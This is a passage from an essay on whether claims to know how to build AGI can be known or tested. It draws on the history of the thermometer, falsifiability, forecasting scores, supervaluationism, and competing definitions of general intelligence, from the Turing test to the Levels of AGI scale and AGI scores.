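Miners know how to get gold out of the ground without a definition of gold that covers every possible case, so the definition premise can't be true if it requires one. A critic could reply that miners never meet Waismann's strange substance, while AI companies are trying to build strange cases. Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother" shows why this is a good reply. The word caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg and the woman who carried the child were always the same person. Once technology made it possible for them to be different people, speakers had to choose which one to call the mother or invent new terms. In humans, the ability to write a fluent essay goes together with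 the ability to remember yesterday's conversation and to learn a new job. If engineers build a machine that can do one of these and not the others, we may not be able to decide from our ordinary use of "intelligent" whether the word applies to it.

Waismann listed intelligence among the interesting concepts that "elude our efforts to pin them down". He gave "planet" as an example of an easy word, which he said we might define as a heavenly body that revolves around the sun. Shapiro and Roberts remark that this has not aged well. In August 2006 astronomers voted for a stricter definition that excluded Pluto, seven months after NASA had launched a spacecraft towards it. The engineers knew at launch how to reach Pluto, but whether they knew how to reach a ninth planet depended on the later vote.

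### How people measured temperature before they could define it

The history of the thermometer is probably the best evidence that people can learn a lot about something before they can define it. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells this history in a book, which NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* follow chapter by chapter.

Thermometer makers faced a version of Meno's puzzle. To mark a scale, they needed a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature, but to know that it did, they seemed to need a thermometer already. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". People had proposed as fixed points the heat of a candle flame, the melting of butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a hand can bear.

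They started with what they could feel, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice. People then built thermoscopes, which contain a fluid that expands as it gets hotter. A thermoscope has no numbers, but it can show which of two things is hotter and whether something stays equally hot. Makers first trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with sensation, and then used them to correct sensation. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope will give the same reading near either hand. People could then use thermoscopes to look for fixed points, which would let them add numbers.

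Chang calls this "epistemic iteration". At each stage people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which may reveal faults in the earlier one. He compares it to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them.

The boiling point of water needed several such corrections. Water boils at different temperatures at different air pressures, so a committee on fixed points, set up by the Royal Society in London in 1776, recommended a standard pressure. Dissolved air was a harder problem. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it, and at normal pressure the water then did not boil until 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam, which stayed close to 100°C even when the water was hotter. About a century later John Aitken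 showed that in perfectly clean air steam was no more reliable than the water, because it needs dust to condense on at the usual temperature. People had relied on the steam point for decades without knowing that it worked because ordinary air is dusty.

Fixed points did not settle the temperatures between them. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100, where their makers had set them to agree, and disagreed elsewhere, according to NYU's figures:

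| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Deciding which liquid was right required knowing the law that relates temperature, *X*, to the volume of the liquid, *Y*. Testing such a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*), requires knowing both *X* and *Y*, but the thermometer was supposed to be the way to find *X*. De Luc mixed known amounts of hot and cold water, calculated what the temperature ought to be, and checked which thermometer came closest. Mercury did best. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, among others, rejected that assumption because of a different theory of heat.

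Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on the theories. He reasoned that temperature, whatever it is, can't have two values in the same place at the same time, so thermometers of one type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass showed 354°C and one made of crystal showed 360.5°C. But when Regnault filled air thermometers with air at different densities, they differed by less than a third of a degree up to about 340°C.

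Regnault published these results in 1847. A year later William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, proposed a theoretical definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Fahrenheit's mercury thermometer was over a century old by then. Some of the earlier work did use theory, as De Luc's calculation shows, and precise calibration depends on theories of heat, according to *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article. But people had made accurate thermometers without first defining temperature, and Regnault knew something about temperature even though he could not define it.

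### Whether general intelligence is like temperature

Temperature suited this approach because people agreed about many clear cases from the beginning, and independent instruments came to agree with one another. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the temperature at which mercury freezes with an electrical thermometer that he had compared with an air thermometer, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. Air, alcohol and an electric current have little in common, so it would be a strange coincidence if thermometers based on them agreed without measuring the same thing.

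General intelligence has some clear cases. Almost nobody thinks a pocket calculator or a chess program is an AGI. A machine would be a clear case of AGI if it had a humanlike body and could learn any job as well as the best human workers, with no more help than they need. It would satisfy OpenAI's charter, Altman's rough test and Hotz's definition, although these differ in almost every other respect. De Luc could boil water whenever he liked, but nobody has such a machine, so nobody can check a proposed test for AGI against an undisputed example. The best substitute is people, who are general in the relevant sense but not machines.

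Using people as the standard creates a problem, because tests that work for people may not work for machines. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and many later studies have found the same. Machines may not show this pattern. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any child but can't read a sentence. A child's score on a vocabulary test may be evidence of ability in other subjects, but we can't assume the same of a computer program's score.

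Epistemic iteration can work for more than physical quantities. In *Sensory Measurements*, Chang and Barwich (2015) argue that tests of the sense of smell count as measurement and that researchers improve them by the same process. Tests of AI systems might improve this way too, though success is not certain. The NYU notes compare iteration to Newton's method for solving equations, in which each guess is used to calculate the next. The method usually gets close to the answer very quickly from a good starting guess, but it may never converge from a bad one.

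Regnault's test would have been inconclusive if every type of thermometer had failed, or if several types had passed but disagreed with one another. Tests of general intelligence could easily produce the second result. Two benchmarks might each rank the same two systems consistently, but in opposite orders. Repeating the tests wouldn't show which system was more general, and we would have to ask what we wanted "general" to mean.

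### What remains of the argument

The definition premise is false as stated. Regnault knew a lot about temperature, and NASA's engineers knew how to reach planets, without definitions that settled every case. The critics' argument also uses "know what *G* is" in two senses. The first premise sounds right because knowing that a method will produce *G* requires being able to recognise *G*, at least in clear cases. The second premise is plausible only if knowing what *G* is means being able to explain it in general, as Plato wanted. People at AI companies can more or less recognise AGI. They may not be able to explain it in general, but they don't need to in order to know that a method will produce a clear case.

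A weaker premise is still defensible: to know that a disputed or borderline thing is *G*, one needs a criterion that settles that case, though not a complete definition. This is close to the premise that Vlastos, Beversluis and Santas attributed to Socrates. Euthyphro needed a reason to think that prosecuting his father was pious, and "this is what piety looks like" was not a reason, because his relatives were looking at the same action and disagreed. With the weaker premise, the argument shows only that if the machine a company expects to build is a disputed case, and the company has no criterion for settling the dispute, it can't know that its method will produce AGI, though it might still know how to build the machine.

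How much this weakens Altman's claim depends on what he expects OpenAI to build. If he expects a program that does part of a skilled job while someone checks its work, he can't know that it will be AGI until he decides whether partial, supervised work is enough. If he expects a machine that can do every job from start to finish without supervision, the machine would count as AGI either way, and he needs evidence that OpenAI can build it.

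## When a vaguely worded claim can be tested

Altman may have a clear idea of the machine he expects OpenAI to build, but outsiders have only his words. They can test his claim if some possible outcome would count against it. Vague wording makes such outcomes harder to identify, but some may still exist.

### Claims that risk being wrong

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity was one of his favourite examples. Einstein had calculated how far the sun would bend the light of distant stars, and the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have measured a different amount.

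Popper contrasted this with the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority drive people's behaviour. An Adlerian can say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save the child needed to prove to himself that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that an Adlerian couldn't explain, and he considered this a weakness of the theory.

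Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about AI's future as a prediction, whether or not it gives a date. Someone who believes such a statement should expect to see different things from someone who doesn't.

Popper also pointed out that a statement with more content is less probable. Suppose the chance of rain on Friday is 50%, the chance of sunshine on Saturday is 60%, and the two are independent. The chance of both is 30%. The combined forecast has more content than either forecast alone and is more likely to be wrong.

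Critics who ask for detail are asking for a less probable claim. "OpenAI will build AGI before 2029 by training larger language models" is less likely to be true than "someone will build AGI one day". But if the detailed claim comes true, the person who made it deserves far more credit.

The psychologist Paul Meehl explained in 1978 that a theory deserves more credit for a correct prediction if the prediction was risky, meaning that it would probably be false unless the theory were true. Suppose he has a theory of the weather and uses it to predict that it will rain at some time next April. Nobody will be impressed when it does. If he predicts rain on seven days of the month and gets exactly seven, people may take some notice, but he could have been lucky. If he names the seven days and is right about all of them, they will want to hear about his theory. There are about two million ways to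 choose seven days out of thirty, so someone without a theory would almost certainly fail. "AI will be better next year" is falsifiable, but it isn't risky, because AI has improved every year for a long time and people with very different theories all expect it to keep improving.

### Fixing the meaning in advance

A forecaster can make a vague claim testable by attaching a procedure to it. The physicist Percy Bridgman went further in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Length, for example, is what we find when we lay a measuring rod end to end along an object and count. The operational definition comes from this idea. It defines a term by a procedure that anyone can carry out to see whether the term applies. An operational definition of AGI might be a list of tests with a pass mark for each.

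The standard objection is that every procedure then defines a separate concept. Astronomers can't lay a rod between the earth and a star, so they measure the distance with light and geometry. Bridgman accepted that the two methods strictly measure different things, which should have different names. Critics such as the philosopher Carl Hempel replied that science would break up into a huge number of unconnected concepts. The history of the thermometer supports them. If "temperature" means one thing for a mercury thermometer and another for an air thermometer, their readings can't conflict, and Regnault had nothing to investigate. Similarly, if each test of AGI defines its own kind of AGI, nobody can ask whether one test is better than another.

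People who run forecasting contests write resolution criteria, the rules by which they will later judge a forecast true or false. These rules apply to one question only and aren't meant to define the words in it. They may capture "AGI" badly, but everyone knows what would make a forecast correct.

Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have a quick check for such criteria called the clairvoyance test, usually credited to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see everything that will ever happen could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will petrol be expensive in 2030?" fails, but it would pass if reworded as "Will the average price of petrol in France on 1 January 2030, according to the French government, be above two euros a litre?"

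The question "Will OpenAI build AGI before 2029?" fails the test because the clairvoyant, who can see every machine OpenAI will build and everything each will do, would still have to ask which of them count as AGI. No amount of AI research would help with that, though it might well help answer a question that passes the test.

### What vagueness costs

The cost of an unclear question shows up as soon as somebody tries to score an answer. Forecasters often use the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

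(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are good. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some company will release "a program that can do an accountant's job" by the end of next year. The company releases one that does most of the job but needs someone to check its tax returns. If the judges count this as a yes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is excellent. If they count it as a no, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%.

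That difference of 0.60 is much larger than the usual differences between people. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a large forecasting tournament, untrained people who worked alone had an average score of 0.189, and the best forecasters had an average of 0.093. In a set of six questions, one dispute over the wording of an 80% forecast would move a person's average by 0.10, which is more than the gap between these two groups.

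The probability can be vague as well as the event. In 1961, the heads of the US armed forces privately agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the phrase thought readers would take it to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

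Conjecture's claim of a "significant probability" of AGI within five years has the same fault. One reader complained that the phrase was undefined, and another replied that it meant a probability at least high enough to be worth drawing to people's attention, which could be 5% or 50% for something that might kill everyone.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose through this kind of vagueness. They used 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, from a tournament that US intelligence officials sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a certain date. People had entered their forecasts as percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the middle of a wider band, to imitate the vaguer terms that analysts use, then recalculated the Brier scores. With three bands, corresponding to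 low, medium and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The researchers also looked separately at "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year.

| Number of bands | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40.4% worse |
| 3 | 11.8% worse | 5.9% worse | 236.1% worse |
| 2 | 31.4% worse | 15.0% worse | 562.0% worse |

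The figures are average changes in score. Those for superforecasters are so large partly because their original scores were very close to zero, and a few questions push the average up. Their median loss with two bands was still 142%. Vague language therefore does the most damage to the most accurate forecasters. For other forecasters, seven agreed bands did little harm, so one who says "likely" from a published list of seven phrases loses very little accuracy.

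This probably understates how much accuracy is lost through ordinary vagueness. The researchers knew which band each forecast belonged to, whereas Kennedy had to guess what "fair" meant. On the other hand, they rounded numbers instead of asking some people to forecast in words, so the study was not a true experiment. Forecasts were also made an average of only 76 days before their questions closed, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of AGI years ahead. And the organisers accepted only questions precise enough for judges to record an answer, so the study measures the effect of vague probabilities for clear events. It can't measure the effect of a vague event, because nobody can score the forecast. Even so, it supports Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), who argue in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* for tournaments that require people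 to give numbers.

Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change our beliefs, gives another way to see the cost. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose you think the odds are 1 to 3 that a company knows how to build AGI. The company says its next model will run a small shop for a month without help. You give this a 90% chance if the company knows how to build AGI and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the model succeeds, the ratio is 90/30 = 3, and the odds rise to 1 to 1. If it fails, the ratio is 10/70 = 1/7, and the odds fall to 1 to 21.

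Suppose the company says only that the next model will be "a meaningful step towards AGI". It could say that about almost any model, whether or not it knows how to build AGI. The probability that it can say so is about 100% in both cases, so the ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 3 whatever happens, and the company should gain no credibility from the statement.

A claim that is compatible with every outcome can still be useful if it fits some outcomes better than others. If a forecaster says there is a 90% chance of rain, a dry day doesn't strictly refute the forecast, as Popper recognised. But a dry day is much less likely if the forecaster is right than if the true chance of rain is 20%, so it is evidence against the forecast.

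### Claims that come out the same on every definition

We can sometimes test a vague claim without choosing a definition. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine first separates vagueness from ambiguity and generality, which people confuse with it. Suppose our only rules are that numbers above 15 are "nice" and numbers below 13 are not. Then "nice" is vague, because nothing settles whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice. Suppose instead that "nice" has two definitions, one covering numbers above 15 and the other covering numbers above 14. Then "nice" is ambiguous, and whether 15 is nice depends on the definition. If "nice" just means "above 15", it is general rather than vague or ambiguous, because it tells us rather little about a number but leaves no case open.

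"Someone will build AGI one day" is general but clear about who and when. The unclear part is "AGI", which is vague about matters such as supervision and ambiguous, since people use it for several different goals.

Fine proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this view supervaluationism. Each precise definition must be admissible, meaning that it respects what the word already means. A definition of "bald" that excludes a man with no hair, for example, is not admissible. By this test, a vague claim is settled when it is true on every admissible definition or false on every one.

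For example, suppose a company says that by 2030 its robot "will be able to run a restaurant kitchen". Three people understand this differently:

- **Loose:** the robot can cook everything on the menu if someone brings it the ingredients.
- **Middle:** it can cook everything on the menu and fetch the ingredients itself.
- **Strict:** it can do all this for a full restaurant on a Saturday night, with nobody in the kitchen to help.

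| What the robot can do in 2030 | Loose | Middle | Strict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It burns half the dishes | False | False | False | The claim is false |
| It cooks well but can't find the onions | True | False | False | Unsettled |
| It runs the kitchen alone on a busy Saturday | True | True | True | The claim is true |

The three people need to argue about words only in the middle case. Each definition in this example includes everything in the one before it, so we can show that the claim is true by checking only the strict definition, or that it is false by checking only the loose one. Not all definitions of AGI are nested like this. One may require a body and little learning, while another requires a great deal of learning and no body, and we would then have to check both. Much of the argument in 2026 over whether AGI has already arrived is about machines that meet some definitions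 but not others.

The rule also lets us reject claims that depend on changing definitions partway through. Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" is unsettled and so is "it is red", but "it is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line puts the blob on both sides. Similarly, suppose a chief executive tells investors that the company has built AGI and tells a regulator that nobody has built it yet. Each statement might be unsettled, but they can't both be true on any single definition, so we can reject the pair without knowing what either audience took "AGI" to mean.

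The word "admissible" is vague too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even "borderline case" has borderline cases. People may disagree about whether ChatGPT falls within the range of things that "AGI" could mean, and we have no sharp list of definitions to check. This is a serious problem for a theory of truth, and Fine himself later proposed a different approach, but it matters less for testing claims. If a claim is false on every definition anyone has seriously proposed, the list's exact limits don't matter. But someone losing an argument can always add a strange new definition that saves the claim, so it is best to agree on the list before the result is known.

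### How to get a testable prediction out of a vague argument

Some claims are too vague even for this. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that we can often still find a testable prediction in the argument for a claim, or in the intuitions behind it. They take the most reasonable falsifiable version of what the person said and test it. This is still useful, but the person may not agree with that version, so the prediction's failure may not refute the original claim.

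Lucas argued that human-like AI is impossible. He set no limit on what a machine could do, so it is hard to see how to test his conclusion. But his argument suggests that advanced AIs should have practical trouble with statements about themselves, and engineers could find out whether they do.

A harder case is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle imagines being locked in a room with instructions for answering questions in Chinese, which he can't read. By following the instructions, he gives the same answers as a Chinese speaker, yet he understands nothing. He concludes that a computer running a program wouldn't understand anything either, even if it behaved exactly like a person. Since his conclusion applies however the computer behaves, no test of its behaviour could prove him wrong.

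From the intuitions around the argument, Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions:

- Philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AIs.
- The AI researchers of Searle's time, who programmed computers with logical rules and labels such as "red" and "block", would not succeed that way.
- A team that builds an AI from brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than an equally good team that only copies what the mind does.

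In 2014 they judged that the first two predictions had come true, because researchers had moved away from the old methods, and that it was too early to judge the third. The second is a real success for Searle, since it could easily have turned out false. The first is a much weaker success, and it shows that a prediction extracted from a vague argument can be just as vague. The prediction was only that philosophical progress "may" help, and researchers could have abandoned the old methods for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

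The method is also open to abuse. A supporter can extract a prediction that is bound to come true, and an opponent can extract a ridiculous one and refute it. Armstrong and colleagues note that Schopenhauer listed the opponent's move among his tricks for winning arguments. They also warn that careful extraction usually leaves a weaker claim than the original seemed to be. By Popper's reasoning, the weaker claim is more likely to be true.

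### Testing the six-month claim

Conjecture's six-month claim came without a definition of AGI or a list of obstacles, but it still has a testable core:

*For every major obstacle that stood between the AI of February 2023 and AGI, the time from the start of serious work on it to its removal is at most six months.*

To test the claim, we need an obstacle to AGI and two dates. We can choose the obstacle without defining AGI, as long as it stands in the way on every reasonable definition.

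The claim is bold because a single obstacle that takes too long to overcome would refute it. If there were ten independent obstacles, each with a 90% chance of being overcome within six months, the chance of overcoming all ten in that time would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A commenter on Conjecture's post tested the claim against three well-known projects. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took at least a year and a half to get AlphaGo to play the board game Go as well as a human professional. It worked on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for at least three years before publishing the version that made it famous. OpenAI took at least two and a half years to get OpenAI Five to play a simplified version of the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. All three teams were large, well funded and focused on one problem, yet the fastest took at least three times as long as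 Conjecture's limit. The commenter still thought AGI was about as likely as not within eight or nine years.

The commenter anticipated the replies that researchers in 2023 had more computing power and could work faster, and that none of these projects had the whole company's attention. Both are fair, but the commenter pointed out that Go, proteins and Dota were narrow problems that suited AI methods unusually well, and the remaining obstacles might not be.

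Conjecture could also reply that these projects may be famous partly because they were long and difficult, while quicker successes attracted less attention. More importantly, all three were finished before 2023, and the claim was about obstacles that remained, so past projects can make it improbable but only a remaining obstacle can refute it.

There was no shortage of candidates. One reader offered to bet that ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences could name more than ten well-defined obstacles that would take longer than six months. Others ignored the request not to name any:

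One reader thought robots were far from being able to load a dishwasher or make an omelette. Another replied that this was mostly not an AI problem, since engineers can redesign a kitchen to suit a machine. By then, engineers had been working on household robots for far longer than six months. But robotics is an obstacle only if AGI needs a body. Hotz thinks it does, but Altman's remote employee wouldn't need one, so robotics can't settle the matter.

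A reader suggested that driving in the real world might require something close to AGI. Companies had spent billions of dollars on automating it over the previous decade, and research teams had raced driverless cars across a desert in 2005. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, mostly ones with mild winters. If driving was an obstacle, it had already lasted many times longer than the six months when Conjecture made its claim. But on some definitions, a machine that could do every office job but not drive would still be an AGI.

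Conjecture's own staff wrote that nobody knew how to make language models truthful. They listed this as a safety problem, but it is also hard to give a whole job to a machine that invents facts. In September 2025, OpenAI's researchers were still publishing papers on why language models make things up. The problem has also lasted well over six months, although people make things up too, and nobody has said how truthful an AGI would have to be.

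**Acting over long periods.** A reader who had worked in AI on and off since 1979 eventually revealed an obstacle he had at first kept secret. He said language models knew a great deal but were poor at pursuing a goal through many steps by themselves. This is the best test of the four because Altman's rough test, OpenAI's charter and Hotz's definition all require an AGI to be able to do long pieces of work.

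METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by how long a task takes skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person three and a half minutes. The first model in its table to reach an hour was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. (METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.) Work on the problem had begun before Conjecture's post, which mentions Adept, a company that was training a neural network to use every piece of software in the world.

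How long this obstacle lasted depends on the length of task a model must complete before we say it has overcome the obstacle, and nobody agreed on a length in advance. If a few minutes is enough, the obstacle was nearly gone when Conjecture's staff were writing, but a machine that can work for only a few minutes can't hold a job. If the threshold is an hour, the obstacle lasted about two years, and for a working day or a week it lasted longer. On every threshold that would matter for AGI, it lasted more than six months, so the testable version of the claim is false.

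Conjecture's staff could still reply that they did not have this obstacle "in mind". Read that way, their sentence described only their own thoughts. If they had thought of no obstacles, it was true whatever happened afterwards, and it gave readers no reason to be alarmed. This isn't the natural reading either, because they next asked whether anyone with technical knowledge truly believed that major obstacles were left.

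The larger idea behind the claim, that AI companies would gradually overcome any obstacle, has held up much better. METR's figures rose from minutes to hours in under three years. Even if each obstacle takes two or three years, people could still overcome them all within five by working on them at the same time.

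## Definitions of general intelligence and what each makes testable

Whether robotics or driving is an obstacle to AGI depends on what an AGI must be able to do. People have tried to define that with a guessing game, a formula, a set of puzzles, a scale, a battery of psychological tests and a sum of money. A machine can easily satisfy one of these definitions and fail another.

### Imitating a person

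Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

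Anyone can run the game without a theory of intelligence, but they have to decide how long the conversation lasts, who asks the questions and what the machine may pretend to be. These choices can affect the result. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and its ignorance. In a more careful study in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants talk to a person and a program side by side for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used a lot of slang, participants picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions the figure was 36%.

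The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that intelligence can't simply consist in giving sensible replies. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour, so we can imagine a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in each of them and passes an hour-long test by looking up its replies. Nobody could build this machine, because the list would not fit into the universe, so it gives us little reason to distrust a pass by a real program. A better reason is that a short chat tests very little of what people want from AGI. A machine could converse well for five minutes but fail to stay useful for a week. Failing the test proves little either, as Turing accepted, because a machine might think, but differently enough from a person that the judge could identify it.

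### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
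- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a maze, a card game or a stock market.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
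- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024. If another environment's shortest program is 20 bits long, its weight is about one in a million, so perfect play in the first counts 1,024 times as much as perfect play in the second. Without some such weighting, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

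Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires knowing K(μ), the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. If we find a program that simulates it, we know that K(μ) is no larger than that program's length, but we can't in general rule out a shorter one. We could try running all the shorter programs, but some would keep running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. The score can at best be estimated, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 for some simple learning programs by testing them on a random sample of environments.

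The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The weights also make environments that need long programs count for practically nothing. A program that simulates an accountant's office would be enormously long, and if it took a million bits, perfect work in that office would add at most 2^(−1,000,000) to the score.

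The formula also doesn't specify a value of Υ at which a machine becomes an AGI, though it could be used to compare the intelligence of two machines. Altman's formula relating intelligence to resources had no threshold for AGI either.

### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build the answers into a program or give it a vast amount of practice. OpenAI Five, for example, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, if two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard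 at an unfamiliar game, the one who needed fewer rounds is more intelligent.

His exact formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses program lengths that cannot be computed, so he also published a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, uses small video games with no instructions. The player has to touch things, see what happens and work out the rules, as a column in Infobae explains. People can solve every game, and a score of 100% means winning as efficiently as they do.

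The definition requires us to know what a system knew at the start. For a model that has read much of the internet, nobody can say how much of a new puzzle is really new. Efficiency may also be more than we need. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term "AGI" before companies did, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet. But if a machine did have to, and could then do every job as well as the best people, it would be odd to refuse to call it general, even though it would score badly on learning efficiency.

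### Levels in place of a line

When Altman told Bloomberg he did not know whether AGI must match the best in a field or the 98th percentile, a team at Google DeepMind had already suggested a way out, which was to give each standard its own name. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg, proposed this scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023):

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
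| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

*Levels of AGI* rates performance separately for narrow systems and for general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman but narrow. In 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and judged that nobody had yet built "Competent AGI." It uses a separate scale for how much a machine may do without supervision.

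DeepMind's scale separates generality from performance, which clears up some confusion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. On DeepMind's scale, his claim is compatible with the view that no machine is yet a competent AGI.

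Uneven systems are hard to classify. If a system is at the 99th percentile in mathematics but the 20th at remembering what a client asked for last week, its level depends on which tasks are on the list of test tasks and what share of them it must pass. Morris and colleagues described what a good list would look like but left others to write it.

### Tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a "well-educated adult" in its range of mental abilities and its skill at each of them. It lists ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and grouping together the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% counts as AGI.

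| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

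The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who had dismissed Altman's claim, and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, which had expected AGI within five years. They agreed on a definition, though they presumably disagreed about how soon anyone would meet it.

It is also the most useful definition here for working out what a company commits itself to when it says "we know how to build AGI." Under this definition, a company that made the claim when GPT-5 came out would have been claiming to know, among other things, how to give a model a lasting memory, which is a specific problem that an outsider could ask about.

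The tests still need human judges, because Hendrycks and colleagues supply tasks that anyone can check by hand rather than an automatic exam. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a conversation sounded natural or a judgement about music was sound. The total score can also hide a serious weakness. A machine with full marks in everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember from one day to the next what its job was. The equal weights were chosen to favour breadth, and nothing in psychology requires them.

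A requirement of 100% is probably too strict as well. A deaf historian would lose most of the marks for hearing, though nobody doubts that she has general intelligence. The ten abilities come from patterns in people's scores, and machines' scores may not follow the same patterns.

The definition deliberately leaves out physical skill and professional know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A machine could score 100% and still be unable to do an accountant's job.

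### What the work is worth

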